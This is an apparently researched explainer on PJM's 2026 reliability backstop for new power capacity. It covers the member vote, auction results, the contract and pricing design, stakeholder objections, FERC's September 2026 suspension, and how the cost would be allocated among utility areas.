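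The staff wanted PJM to buy enough to cover its entire shortfall. Suppose PJM was 6,800 MW short and buyers signed up for 3,000 MW. Under the coalition's plan, PJM would buy only the 3,000 MW. Under the staff's plan, it would try to buy 6,800 MW, less any new supply that companies had arranged for themselves, and would charge load-serving entities whether or not they had signed up.

The two groups also disagreed about location. The coalition wanted new plants to be reasonably close to the customers they would serve, which could reduce the need for new transmission lines. The staff wanted a single purchase for the whole region. PJM's *Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026), the version of the staff's proposal that went to the vote, explains that PJM does not forecast 15 years ahead how much power its lines will be able to carry into each area.

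Only the coalition's plan passed, with more than two-thirds of the sector-weighted vote. The staff's plan got less than half of the 3.335 votes it needed, as PJM's *Supplemental Voting Results* (2026) show.

| Sector | For | Against | Abstained | Sector's yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Generation owners | 8 | 7 | 2 | 0.533 |
| Other suppliers | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0.545 |
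| Electric distributors | 2 | 15 | 3 | 0.118 |
| End-use customers | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0.000 |
| Total | 19 | 51 | 9 | 1.496 |

The staff's plan won narrow majorities only among generation owners and other suppliers. All nine consumer advocates who voted opposed it, as did every industrial customer in their sector. Power producers were divided, with Talen and Invenergy voting for it and Constellation and NRG voting against it. Amazon's energy company also voted against it. Members could support more than one proposal, and Dominion's Virginia utility voted for the staff's plan even though Dominion was a sponsor of the coalition's.

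Other proposals did even worse with some sectors. One from MN8, a renewable energy company, won the votes of only one transmission owner and five of the 11 generation owners who voted for or against it, according to PJM's *Supplemental Voting Results* (2026) for that proposal. End-use customers opposed it unanimously. Even if it had won every vote in the other two sectors, its score would have been only 2.58.

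The coalition's supporters argued that its proposal would protect households. In *PJM Membership Votes on New Policies to Handle Data Center Load*, Tom Rutigliano of the Natural Resources Defense Council said the public would not be "stuck with the bill" for plants built to serve data centers. That was more likely under a voluntary plan, because PJM would buy only what someone had agreed to pay for. Households would still depend on load-serving entities to pass the cost on to the right customers.

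After the vote, Mills said the board would try to combine the winning backstop design with ideas from the failed plans for cutting power. Swett also asked PJM to poll its members on questions that FERC had written, mostly about the boundary between federal and state authority. Advanced Energy United called the request unprecedented. The poll closed on July 10, the day PJM had planned to file.

### The July auction

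While members were voting on the backstop, PJM was opening the base auction that would determine the backstop's size. Companies submitted offers for 2028/2029 between June 30 and July 7. On July 2, a heat wave pushed demand on PJM's grid to 168,158 MW, breaking the 2006 record of 165,600 MW. PJM estimated that customers had cut their use by 5,000 to 6,000 MW on request.

PJM announced the auction result on July 14. The price reached the ceiling of $325 per megawatt-day, 2.5% lower than in December. PJM secured 138,318 MW through the auction, and some utilities arranged another 10,864 MW for themselves. The total was 6,831 MW below the reliability requirement.

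| | December 2025 auction (2027/2028) | July 2026 auction (2028/2029) |
|---|---|---|
| Price ($ per MW-day) | 333.44 | 325 |
| Price times capacity sold ($ billion) | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Capacity secured, including self-supply (MW) | 145,777 | 149,182 |
| Reliability requirement (MW) | 152,400 | 156,013 |
| Shortfall (MW) | 6,623 | 6,831 |

Supply grew by about 3,400 MW between the two auctions, but the requirement grew by about 3,600 MW. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) repeats the company's warning that a price ceiling can reduce investment.

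### Why the board rejected the voluntary plan

On July 27, PJM's board told staff to file a mandatory version of the backstop. In its letter, the board acknowledged that the coalition's plan had the members' support and contained useful ideas. But it concluded that voluntary subscriptions "would not provide sufficient assurance" that PJM would buy enough capacity to cover the shortfall. It cited two consecutive auctions that had fallen well short, the retirement of about 15 GW of plants since 2022, and a forecast of about 70 GW of new demand from large customers by 2038.

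The board had good reason to doubt that enough buyers would volunteer. New capacity makes the whole grid more reliable, so a company could refuse to subscribe and still benefit from what others bought. Subscribers would also take on a 15-year cost without knowing exactly what they would face if they didn't subscribe, because FERC had not yet ruled on when PJM could cut power to large customers.

A mandatory purchase has the opposite risk, that customers pay for plants to serve data centers that never open. The July plan allowed PJM to buy less if companies arranged new supply themselves, but it had no general provision for buying less if demand forecasts fell. This weakness mattered by November, when utilities had sharply lowered their forecasts.

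The board kept the staff's approach to quantity but used the same kind of price limit as the coalition, an average across all the winning offers.

| Proposal | How much PJM would buy | Price limit ($ per MW-day) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, April | About 15 GW, less private contracts, with final amounts set by utilities | Undecided |
| Staff, June | The 2028/2029 shortfall, less new supply already arranged | 555 for each offer |
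| Utilities and Data Center Coalition, June | The amount that buyers requested | 555 on average |
| Board, July | The 2028/2029 shortfall, less new supply already arranged | 555 on average |

The board also reversed one of its January decisions. In January, it had refused to remove new data centers from the demand that PJM covers in its base auctions, arguing that prices would probably stay at the maximum anyway and that the data centers' owners would escape capacity charges at other customers' expense. In July, it decided to leave additional large customers out of the demand forecasts for auctions from 2029/2030 onward until they brought enough new capacity to serve themselves.

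Consumer advocates and state legislators had called for such a change, which Rutigliano estimated would save customers nearly $10 billion a year. The board now argued that existing customers should not pay higher prices because of data centers that had not brought their own supply. To protect everyone else's service, PJM would rely on a separate proposal to cut power to those data centers during shortages.

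### The plan PJM filed on July 31

PJM filed the backstop under section 205 in docket ER26-3380. If FERC accepted it unchanged, PJM would take offers from September 30 to October 21 and announce the winners by December 2, before the next base auction. FERC's 60 days to act would end on September 29, so PJM could still start the auction in September, the month the signatories had named.

The starting target was 6,831 MW. PJM would reduce it for three kinds of new supply:

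- private contracts for new capacity to serve new customers;
- new plants in utilities' approved long-term plans;
- commitments by large customers to cut their own use on request.

If companies documented 2,000 MW of such arrangements, for example, PJM would try to buy only 4,831 MW. The plan excluded utilities that supply all their own capacity outside the base auction and allowed a few others to opt out under narrow conditions.

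Private matchmaking would continue for six to nine months. Developers who failed to find a buyer could bid in the auction, and those who lost could return to matchmaking. A developer could not withdraw an auction bid to take a better private offer.

### Which plants could compete

The backstop was open to any technology, including batteries and groups of customers who agreed to cut their electricity use. The Energy Department had emphasized "baseload" plants in January, but PJM's rules did not favor them. A project had to add new capacity to the system and be operating by June 1, 2032. It could use a retired plant's rights to connect to the grid, or those of a plant whose owner had announced its closure by April 10, 2026.

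Capacity that PJM had already bought in a base auction did not qualify, because counting it again would not shrink the shortfall. Existing plants whose owners only postponed retirement did not qualify either. The staff's June proposal excluded plants running under the Energy Department's emergency orders, such as the Eddystone units. PJM still wanted older plants to stay open. In a February letter to the governor of Illinois and a former governor of New Jersey, Mills (2026) had urged states to use their own powers to delay retirements.

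Under the June proposal, bidders first had to show that they could finish on time. Developers of new plants had to show that they controlled the site, had a construction schedule and plans for permits and financing, and had arranged to buy major equipment. They also needed experience with similar projects or a contractor who had it. Gas plants needed evidence of a fuel supply. These requirements address a familiar problem for PJM, as developers had abandoned many earlier projects after signing agreements to connect to the grid.

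However, a project did not need a finished interconnection study, and winning gave it no priority in the queue. The developer had to estimate the cost of any grid upgrades, include that estimate in its offer and pay the difference if the actual cost was higher.

### How PJM would choose the winners

PJM would rank the remaining offers first by the year they could start delivering capacity, then by cost. An offer of $500 per megawatt-day starting in 2029/2030 would rank above one of $350 starting in 2031/2032. The staff reasoned that plants opening soonest would do the most to relieve the 2028/2029 shortage.

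This ranking tends to favor batteries, upgrades to existing plants and agreements to cut demand, which can be ready faster than a large gas or nuclear plant. PJM could choose an expensive project over cheaper long-term capacity because the expensive one starts earlier. It might reach the slower projects only if the faster ones did not fill the target.

When two offers started in the same year, PJM would compare their levelized cost, which converts prices that vary over time into one constant price. The June proposal gives this formula:

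Levelized cost = present value of (price × megawatts) ÷ present value of megawatts

Its discount rate was 9.5% a year, so later payments count for less. Suppose a developer asks for $400 per megawatt-day in the first five years and $600 in the next ten, for the same number of megawatts. The simple average is $533, but the levelized cost is about $502, because the higher payments come later.

PJM chose $555 as its price limit because that was the highest price on the 2028/2029 demand curve before the collar lowered it to $325. In May, staff had suggested setting the limit at two standard deviations above the mean offer. Bidders could have raised that limit by asking for higher prices, which a fixed limit prevents.

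In the staff's June version, PJM would have rejected any offer above $555. The board instead applied the limit to the average levelized cost of the winning offers, weighted by megawatts, to give bidders more flexibility. PJM could accept 1,000 MW at $870, for instance, if it also accepted 3,000 MW at $450, because the average would be $555. The change let PJM accept a few expensive projects without raising the maximum total cost.

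Each winner would receive the price it had offered instead of a common clearing price. Staff thought this reduced the need to check whether large companies were inflating their offers, because one high offer could not raise everyone else's price. They conceded that sellers would probably bid what they thought PJM was willing to pay rather than what their projects cost.

PJM would accept or reject each project as a whole. If it had 300 MW left to buy and the next project was 500 MW, it would skip that project and look for a smaller one, even at a higher price. If nothing fit, it would buy slightly less than its target.

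### How PJM would pay them

The contracts would cover up to 15 delivery years, from 2028/2029 to 2042/2043. PJM fixed the end date, so a plant that opened later would get a shorter contract. One that opened on June 1, 2032, the last permitted date, would get 11 years. The signatories had asked for 15 years of price certainty, but only plants ready by June 2028 would get it, and large plants are difficult to build that quickly.

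PJM proposed to pay winners through a contract for differences, the same basic arrangement Maryland used in *Hughes*. The plant's owner would offer its capacity in PJM's regular auctions at $0, so that the capacity would almost certainly sell, and would receive the market price. PJM would then pay the owner the difference if the market price was below the contract price, or collect the difference if it was above.

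In the staff's example, a 100 MW plant with a contract at $400 per megawatt-day would receive $40,000 a day whether the market price was $300 or $500.

This guarantee has limits that matter to a lender. It covers only capacity, so the owner still bears the risk of low electricity prices. PJM considered a contract covering all of a plant's income but decided it would be too complicated and might weaken the incentive to perform well in the other markets. The owner also bears the risk that PJM will lower the plant's reliability rating. If a lower rating cut the example plant's unforced capacity from 100 MW to 90 MW, its guaranteed income would fall to $36,000 a day.

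Owners who missed their start date would pay 20% of the contract price until the plant opened. For 100 MW at $500 per megawatt-day, that is $10,000 a day. PJM would cancel the rest of the contract after three years of delay. Owners would not pay the charge if unfinished grid upgrades were the only cause of the delay.

### The most the backstop could cost

If PJM bought the full 6,831 MW at an average of $555 per megawatt-day, the plants' guaranteed income would be about $1.38 billion a year:

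6,831 MW × $555 × 365 days ≈ $1.38 billion

Over 15 years, that comes to about $20.8 billion. The actual total would almost certainly be lower, because few plants could start in June 2028. If every plant started in June 2031, the contracts would run for 12 years and the maximum would be about $16.6 billion.

Much of this money would come from the regular capacity market, so the separate backstop charge would be smaller. The table shows how the annual maximum would divide at three market prices.

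| Market price ($ per MW-day) | Income from the capacity market ($ billion a year) | Backstop charge ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 175 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| 325 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 555 | 1.38 | 0 |

If the market price stayed at $325, the backstop charge would total about $8.6 billion over 15 years. If the price rose above $555, the plants' owners would pay money back. Customers also fund the plants' capacity market income through their ordinary capacity charges, so a high market price would reduce the backstop charge without lowering the total that customers pay for the plants.

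At $325, the annual backstop charge would equal about 3.5% of the $16.4 billion value of July's base auction. PJM planned to assign the largest shares to the areas expecting the most growth in demand.

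## Why do power producers and other market participants object?

Few of the companies and groups that commented on the backstop wanted PJM to buy nothing. Power producers mainly feared that long contracts for new plants would lower what existing plants earn. Large buyers wanted to choose their own suppliers, and consumer advocates feared that households would pay for plants meant for data centers that never open. PJM heard these arguments for months before it filed, and according to PJM (2026), a request for information drew close to 450 submissions.

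Most of the objections concern policy. Such objections are hard to win at FERC because it must accept a just and reasonable plan even if a critic has a better one. The legal objections concern unfair treatment of existing plants and the line between federal and state authority.

### The backstop that producers and technology companies wanted

Some producers had proposed a backstop two months before the White House did. The *Joint Stakeholder Package* (2025), from Amazon, Calpine, Constellation, Google, Microsoft, and Talen, called for PJM to offer multi-year commitments whenever a base auction secured less than 98% of the reliability requirement. The December 2025 auction secured 95.7%.

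| | Companies' framework, November 2025 | PJM's filing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When PJM buys | After any base auction below 98% of the requirement | Once, after the 2028/2029 auction |
| Longest contract | 7 years | 15 years |
| Price | The top of the demand curve | An average of up to $555 per MW-day |
| Existing plants | Eligible if PJM's rules let them offer above the top of the curve | Eligible only for capacity they add |
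| When it ends | After the auctions for 2028/2029 to 2031/2032 | After one purchase |

The companies wanted the auction to select shorter contracts first and to let some expensive existing plants compete. Their advice on forecasting was closer to the Statement's, since they too would have counted a large new customer only if it had made a real commitment.

After January, producers took different positions. Talen's chief executive, Mac McFarland, wrote in Utility Dive that his company had for months supported both a backstop and a short extension of the price collar. Constellation and Vistra accepted a single auction in September 2026 but wanted protection for existing plants. In a survey by PJM (2026), NRG supported a limited purchase to fill a known shortfall, as long as it did not become the main source of funding for new plants. Invenergy wanted PJM to use the backstop rule already in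 its tariff, with minimal changes, and to buy no more than it needed.

The trade groups were less enthusiastic. The Electric Power Supply Association (EPSA)'s statement on the July 2025 auction, *PJM Auction Results Deliver Clear Market Signal*, called for "market signals, not political agendas" to guide energy decisions. This was a general principle, stated six months before the White House proposal. P3 pointed to PJM's incremental auctions as the normal remedy.

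### How a contract for a new plant can hurt an old one

Suppose a small region has one power plant, which sells 1,000 MW of capacity. Supply is tight, and the demand curve sets a price of $300 per megawatt-day. A developer could add 500 MW but needs $400, so it does not build. PJM then offers the developer a contract at $400. The new plant must offer its capacity at $0 in the regular auction, and the extra supply lowers the price to $150.

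| | Before the contract | After the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity sold (MW) | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Market price ($ per MW-day) | 300 | 150 |
| Existing plant's income ($ per day) | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| New plant's market income ($ per day) | 0 | 75,000 |
| New plant's backstop payment ($ per day) | 0 | 125,000 |
| Customers' total cost ($ per day) | 300,000 | 350,000 |

Customers pay 17% more and get 50% more capacity, but the existing plant's owner loses half its income. If the old plant then needs a repair that is worthwhile only at a price of $200 or more, the owner may close it, leaving the region with 500 MW, half of what it had before PJM intervened.

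Constellation, Vistra, and Earthrise's *Joint Stakeholder Reliability Backstop Procurement Proposal* (2026) warns that existing plants could retire early. More than 36 GW of PJM's plants are over 50 years old, and the three companies think a single major breakdown could lead an owner to retire one. Dynegy, a Vistra subsidiary, had told PJM in February that paying new and existing plants different prices would probably cause "premature retirements". Buckeye Power, an electric cooperative that owns plants, raised the same concern.

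The best reply is that PJM is short of capacity, and filling that shortage would not create a surplus. If the backstop exactly closed the 2028/2029 gap, the price on the approved demand curve would be about $420. That is still above the collar's $325 ceiling, so existing plants would lose nothing while the collar lasts.

Power producers could lose money from 2030/2031, when the collar is due to end. At 2028/2029 levels, closing the gap could lower the price from about $550 to $420 per MW-day, which would cost the owner of 1,000 MW about $47 million a year. Any new plant would have that effect, with or without a contract. The price would fall much further only if PJM bought too much capacity or demand was lower than expected. The board's July decision to leave additional large customers out of future auctions also pushes prices down, because it limits demand while the contracted plants enter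 at $0.

### The producers' remedies

Constellation, Vistra, AlphaGen, and Earthrise first proposed paying old and new plants the same price. Their *Joint Stakeholder Proposal for a Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026) called for a single price, capped at $420, for both the base auction and the backstop. Paying $420 instead of $325 for the capacity PJM bought in July's base auction would add about $4.8 billion a year. With a market price of $325, a separate backstop charge would cost only about $570 million a year, even if PJM bought its full target at $555.

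By June, Constellation, Vistra, and Earthrise had proposed a narrower change. PJM would exclude the backstop plants and the large customers those plants were meant to serve from its base auctions until the last contract expired. The companies gave three examples, each starting with a purchase of 10,000 MW.

| New demand that arrives (MW) | Demand removed from the base auction (MW) | Plants removed from the base auction (MW) | Effect on the base auction |
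|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | None |
| 12,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | PJM must buy for another 2,000 MW of demand |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | None, and the surplus plants sell only energy |

In the last case, this protection would have PJM ignore 5,000 MW of contracted capacity that it did not need for new customers and pay existing plants as if that capacity did not exist. Households would avoid paying twice only if data centers covered the whole cost of the contracts.

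The American Clean Power Association, a trade group, suggested that contracted plants stay in the base auctions but offer at a price linked to their contracts instead of $0, which would put less pressure on existing plants. But an expensive contracted plant might fail to sell its capacity, and PJM could then buy substitute capacity even though customers were already supporting that plant. PJM's July plan kept the $0 offers.

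### Would one backstop lead to another?

Producers also worry that if PJM rescues the market once, developers who have not yet decided whether to build may wait for the next 15-year contract instead of relying on one-year capacity prices. Constellation, Vistra, and Earthrise pointed out that about 220 GW of projects had applied in PJM's latest round of connection studies. The backstop could support only a small fraction of these projects, so developers of the rest would still need a market they trusted.

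The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents households, told PJM that even the prospect of a backstop could cause developers to delay projects. It said PJM should act quickly because uncertainty about the rules would prolong these delays. It also wanted PJM to be ready to hold further backstops, under criteria set in advance, if data center demand continued to outpace supply.

PJM answers that this is a one-time purchase while it reforms the wider market. That promise is hard to make credible after the price collar was extended. MN8, a renewable energy company, thought buyers would refuse to sign private contracts priced far above the collar, even contracts covering years after 2030, because they would expect PJM to hold prices down again.

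Still, refusing to hold a backstop auction would not by itself restore confidence. Prices in the one-year capacity auctions had already failed to attract enough capacity, even at the price ceiling. The producers' argument is strongest as a reason to finish the market reforms soon.

The length of the contracts makes those reforms harder. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, objected that 15-year commitments would outlast PJM's planned market reform by a decade, and suggested five to ten years. Vistra favored allowing up to 15 years but accepting shorter offers first. Tenaska, a power plant developer, wanted at least 15 years because a longer contract allows a lower annual price.

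Tenaska's point is that a shorter contract requires a developer to recover its investment through higher annual revenue. At 9.5% interest, recovering $100 million takes about $12.8 million a year over 15 years, but $20.2 million a year over seven. A shorter contract can still be cheaper overall if the plant earns enough after the contract ends, but the developer then has to persuade a lender to count on that income.

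### Buyers who want to sign their own contracts

Data center companies objected more to PJM choosing capacity for them than to paying for it. According to Joint EDCs and Data Center Coalition's *Reliability Backstop Procurement Package* (2026), a load-serving entity should decide how much PJM buys for it because it is already legally responsible for supplying its customers. The utilities and data center companies that made this proposal thought there was too little time to finish private contracts before September.

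MN8 made the fullest case for private contracts. A data center that can open late might accept the risk of construction delays for a lower price. A buyer with many suppliers can tolerate one failure more easily than one that relies on a single plant. PJM's standard contract cannot reflect these differences, so developers may charge extra for risks that a particular buyer would have accepted for a small discount.

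Location also matters to these buyers, because if PJM bought a plant in Illinois for a data center in Virginia, transmission limits could leave Virginia short of supply and raise prices there. The Joint EDCs and the Data Center Coalition suggested that PJM buy no more than about 500 MW in the west for delivery to the mid-Atlantic and Dominion areas.

PJM replied that companies could still sign their own contracts and reduce the target. In August, PJM (2026) told state legislators that this adjustment would respect large customers' preferences and any state programs overlapping with the purchase. That would not have helped companies that were still negotiating in September. MN8 had asked PJM to wait until early 2027, and PJM is aiming for March 1 in its amended October filing, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026).

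A voluntary purchase would still let companies benefit without subscribing, but MN8 pointed out that during shortages PJM could cut power to large customers who had brought no capacity. If that threat is credible, there is much less need to buy capacity for them. PJM did not yet have FERC's approval for such cuts when it filed the backstop.

### Paying for data centers that never open

Consumer advocates wanted data centers to carry the risk of a mistaken forecast. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel told PJM that ordinary demand would grow by about 3 GW over a decade and data center demand by about 70 GW. It argued that the existing three-auction backstop was enough for everyone else, and that PJM should buy only what data centers had committed to pay for. New Jersey's Division of Rate Counsel and Illinois' Citizens Utility Board also wanted large customers to bear the cost of any plants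 that proved unnecessary.

*Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power* (Azhar, 2026) reported on September 1 that the Maryland office estimated the plan could expose customers to as much as $562 million in long-term costs. The figure is far below the possible cost across PJM, so it presumably covers only Maryland or only part of the charge.

Cooperatives that own power plants had a related complaint. Old Dominion Electric Cooperative told PJM it would be unreasonable to charge a supplier that had already secured enough generation for its customers. East Kentucky Power Cooperative (2026), which serves 1.2 million people, wrote to Wright and Swett on August 6 that it had "deep concerns" about PJM's proposals.

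Some producers shared the worry about buying too much, because a surplus would lower their income. Vistra wanted PJM to base its target on an actual auction shortfall instead of a long-range forecast, and PJM did so. Constellation, Vistra, and Earthrise also said PJM should only adjust the target downward. But an auction shortfall also depends on a forecast, because PJM sets the reliability requirement from expected demand.

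The drop in utilities' forecasts has made this the most persuasive objection to the July plan. Howland reported that Jefferies' low estimate of the need was 630 MW. If that estimate was right and PJM had bought 6,831 MW at the maximum average price, it would have guaranteed about $1.26 billion a year to plants it did not need. Customers would have recovered some of that money through lower capacity prices, which would have reduced existing plants' revenue.

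Buying too little is also a risk, because utilities could raise their forecasts again and a plant takes years to build. PJM now plans to update the target as late as possible before signing contracts, which is a sensible response.

### The market monitor's alternative

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, agreed that data centers needed new plants but did not want PJM to buy those plants at other customers' risk. The monitor's *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026) puts the capacity costs that data centers have already imposed on existing customers at $23 billion, nearly half of the $47 billion total for the three base auctions covering 2025/2026 to 2027/2028.

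Under the monitor's plan, PJM would exclude from its next two base auctions any data center that was not running by June 1, 2026. The utility or other supplier serving the data center would have to ensure that the data center signed a 15-year contract with a new power plant. A data center without a contract could join a separate auction to find one. If it did neither, it would face power cuts when supply was short.

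Each data center would state how much capacity it wanted, so neither PJM nor the utilities would have to forecast its demand. PJM would match the winning plants with data centers, and the two sides would sign contracts. If a data center canceled its project, only it and the plant's owner would bear the loss. Under PJM's plan, load-serving entities would still owe the money and might pass the cost on to households.

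The monitor's eligibility rules were much stricter than PJM's. They excluded upgrades, plants that had retired after June 1, 2025, and agreements to cut demand. A new plant had to be in the same local area as the data center, and its output had to reasonably match the data center's electricity use hour by hour. Solar panels alone would not meet the hourly requirement, but adding batteries might be enough.

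This design would protect households better than PJM's if regulators enforced it. It would probably attract fewer bids, because it limits location and technology and because each developer would depend on one or a few data centers to pay for 15 years. The American Clean Power Association called the monitor's plan "elegant". Zenobe, a battery storage company, liked most of it but told PJM that PJM should be the buyer.

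The monitor, Monitoring Analytics, had proposed much the same separation in February in *Proposed backstop auction design* (2026). By the time members considered the June version, PJM was already taking offers for 2028/2029 with data centers included. The board later adopted a milder form of the idea, starting with 2029/2030.

While PJM was still designing the backstop, its market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, also warned of conditions for "a return to cost of service regulation", according to Utility Dive. Under that system, regulators let a utility recover the cost of its plants from customers, who carry most of the risk of bad investments. A 15-year guarantee moves PJM some way in that direction, although developers would still compete for contracts and bear the risk of construction costs.

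### What counts as new capacity, and who bears the risk?

Consumer advocates and clean energy groups wanted strict limits on which plants could compete. Shapiro's office warned PJM against "shell games" in which owners relabel existing plants as new, raising costs without adding supply. The American Clean Power Association opposed paying owners to delay retirements. PJM largely agreed with them.

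Some producers thought PJM's eligibility rules were too strict. Vistra and Constellation's *Expanded Eligibility for Resources Participating in PJM’s RBA* (2026) asked PJM to admit new plants that take over the grid connection of a retiring plant. The July plan allowed this in many cases.

PJM's June proposal barred a solar farm's owner from entering a new battery that used spare room on the farm's existing grid connection. The developers REV Renewables, LS Power, Middle River Power, and Geronimo Power also objected to this rule, arguing in *PJM Reliability Backstop Procurement Design* (2026) that such a battery adds real capacity without needing new connection rights. PJM wanted a clear boundary to avoid disputes about what was new. That is a legitimate reason, but the boundary excludes some projects that could open quickly, and speed was supposed to be the priority.

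The same companies objected to bearing the risk that PJM would lower a plant's reliability rating. PJM publishes rating forecasts for ten years, not 15, and an owner cannot control changes elsewhere on the grid that affect the rating. Suppose a developer needs $40,000 a day from a plant rated at 100 MW. If it expects the rating to fall to 90 MW, it must bid about $444 per megawatt-day. If it fears a fall to 80 MW, it must bid $500, and customers will pay that price even if the rating never falls that far.

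The developers wanted PJM to publish a 15-year forecast of ratings and base payments on it, as long as the plant itself had not deteriorated. This might lower bids, but a plant with a lower rating contributes less to reliability, so customers would be paying for capacity they no longer had. Developers would also have less reason to avoid technologies whose ratings may fall sharply.

They also considered the $555 limit too low because PJM had based it on old construction costs. The board's switch to an average limit partly addressed this objection, but it does not help if every new plant costs more than $555.

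Zenobe objected to paying each winner its own bid. It preferred a single price for all winners, which gives a developer no reason to bid above its true costs. PJM's staff were more worried that one inflated offer would raise everyone's payment.

### Does the plan favor gas?

Environmental groups criticized the January Statement for leaving out renewable energy. In *Clean Energy Advocates Criticize ‘Glaring’ Omission in White House Plan* (Inside Climate News), Julia Kortrey of Evergreen Action called clean energy the fastest and cheapest way to meet data centers' demand. Elowyn Corby of Vote Solar welcomed the idea of charging data centers but worried that an emergency process would favor new gas plants over renewable projects that had waited years to connect.

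The administration's other policies gave power producers and other market participants reason for suspicion. Earlier in January, PJM had told a court that the federal government's attempt to block offshore wind was making it harder for the grid operator to supply reliable power. On the day of the White House announcement, a federal judge allowed Dominion to resume building its $11 billion wind farm off Virginia.

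PJM's actual rules address much of this criticism. Any technology can compete, and PJM ranks offers by how soon they can deliver, which should help batteries. Voltus, which pays customers to cut their electricity use, expected gigawatts of small-scale projects to win under a well-designed backstop. Claire Lang-Ree of the Natural Resources Defense Council had feared that gas plants would "cut in front" of clean projects waiting to connect, but PJM's plan gave winners no priority in the queue.

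Gas plants would still have an advantage over solar farms in an auction "open to any technology." PJM pays for unforced capacity, which is adjusted for reliability, and it gives a gas plant a much higher reliability rating than a solar farm of the same size. This is a reasonable way to buy reliability, but it means the auction may not produce an even mix of technologies.

The Sierra Club objected that the shortage existed mainly because projects already waiting had not been connected to the grid. Connecting them faster would help without committing customers to 15 years of payments. But many projects had stalled after finishing PJM's studies. A long contract can help those that lack financing, but it cannot resolve delays in getting permits or turbines.

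### Which objections are legal?

If PJM pays a new plant more than an existing one for the same product, the existing plant's owner can argue that this is undue discrimination, which the Federal Power Act forbids. FERC relied on equal treatment around 2009, when it refused Maryland's request to lengthen PJM's price guarantee for certain new plants. PJM can reply that the plants are in different positions, because only the new one reduces the shortfall and only its developer needs a long contract to start building. The Act allows different treatment for a good reason. A shortage of more than 6,000 MW looks like one, but PJM's case would be harder to make if the gap were 630 MW.

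The limits of federal authority matter more for the alternatives than for the purchase itself. Monitoring Analytics would put the obligations it proposes in the Reliability Assurance Agreement, which binds load-serving entities, and cited *Hughes* to show that FERC's capacity rules override conflicting state action. But *Hughes* concerned a state's attempt to set a wholesale price. The Court did not decide whether FERC can require a utility to put conditions on a data center's retail service, and states would probably contest such a requirement.

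Constellation, Vistra, and Earthrise saw a similar problem in PJM's original plan for mandatory power cuts to large customers. They urged PJM to file any such plan separately so that a lawsuit over it would not delay the backstop, and PJM kept the two proposals separate.

Some critics wanted to undo the effect of data centers on past auctions, but PJM told the legislators that rerunning those auctions would be "contrary to established precedent". The Delmarva ruling supports PJM's position.

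Objections to the size of the purchase, its price and the length of the contracts are policy arguments, but they can still matter in court if FERC ignores them or answers them badly. According to Troutman Energy Report, FERC left three matters for further argument when it accepted the plan in September, and the treatment of existing plants was not one of them. The three were how to share the cost, what happens when a transmission owner leaves PJM, and how much collateral load-serving entities must post.

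## What did FERC decide in September 2026, and what has PJM filed since?

On September 29, 2026, FERC accepted PJM's backstop plan but suspended it for five months while it examined three rules: how to share the cost, what a company would owe if it left PJM, and how much collateral load-serving entities must post. PJM filed new versions of those rules on October 29 and now plans to take bids in March 2027. FERC normally has 60 days to act on such a filing, which gives it until December 28. The purchase may shrink to less than a tenth of its original size.

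### Accepted but suspended

The order came one day before PJM had planned to start taking bids. According to Troutman Energy Report, FERC sent the three rules to a paper hearing, which it decides on written evidence. It also opened a section 206 case, which it would need in order to impose its own rules after the hearing.

FERC encouraged PJM to avoid the hearing by filing a new section 205 proposal that addressed the commission's concerns. This was probably faster, since PJM could write the new rules itself and expect an answer within about two months, while a hearing has no fixed end date. The suspension ends around March 1, 2027, when the July rules could take effect even if the hearing was unfinished. PJM could then have signed 15-year contracts before anyone knew for certain who would pay for them.

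PJM Inside Lines, the company's news site, reported that FERC had "largely accepted" the plan, while Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, wrote that FERC had only partially approved it and had focused on cost allocation. Both descriptions are defensible. The three issues in the hearing did not include the length of the contracts, the $555 price limit, the ranking of offers or the rules on which plants could compete. But PJM could not begin the auction, and its members had been more divided over who pays than over any other question.

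FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, used blunter language than the order and called the situation a "mess". She was partly responsible for it, because PJM's board had dropped its staff's March 2027 date for the auction after she criticized that date. The auction is now scheduled for March 2027 again.

### How the July plan divided the cost

PJM planned to divide the cost of the backstop first among the areas that utilities and cooperatives serve, and then among the load-serving entities in each area.

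An area's share depended on how much its large customers' demand would grow between the summers of 2026 and 2028 under PJM's 2026 load forecast. PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement Execution* (2026), an August presentation to members, listed shares for 14 of the 29 areas, and the other 15 would have paid nothing.

The table shows the five largest shares. The last two columns multiply each area's megawatts by the maximum average price and by the collateral PJM wanted per megawatt.

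| Area | Forecast growth, 2026 to 2028 (MW) | Share of cost | Share of target (MW) | Maximum payment ($ million a year) | Collateral ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio | 2,019 | 22.4% | 1,527 | 309 | 2.29 |
| Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative | 1,722 | 19.1% | 1,303 | 264 | 1.95 |
| ComEd (northern Illinois) | 1,173 | 13.0% | 887 | 180 | 1.33 |
| PPL (Pennsylvania) | 1,085 | 12.0% | 821 | 166 | 1.23 |
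| Dominion's own area | 983 | 10.9% | 743 | 151 | 1.11 |
| Nine other areas | 2,051 | 22.7% | 1,551 | 314 | 2.33 |
| Total | 9,033 | 100% | 6,831 | 1,384 | 10.25 |

In the second step, each area's electric distributor, the company that runs the local lines, would tell PJM how many megawatts of the obligation belonged to each load-serving entity. In an example from PJM, the backstop costs $90,000 on a given day and one area has 450 MW of a 2,000 MW target, so the area owes 22.5% of the cost, or $20,250. A load-serving entity responsible for 400 of those 450 MW pays $18,000, and another pays the rest. The distributor could update these assignments daily as customers changed suppliers.

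If a distributor assigned nothing, PJM would spread the area's charge across all its customers, including households.

Charging the areas where demand is growing makes sense, because their growth caused most of the shortage. East Kentucky Power Cooperative, one of the plan's critics, had no share of the charges under this formula. Old Dominion Electric Cooperative had a better complaint, having told PJM that a supplier with enough generation for its customers should not have to pay. Only new capacity could reduce an area's share, so a supplier that had bought a power plant years earlier got no credit for it.

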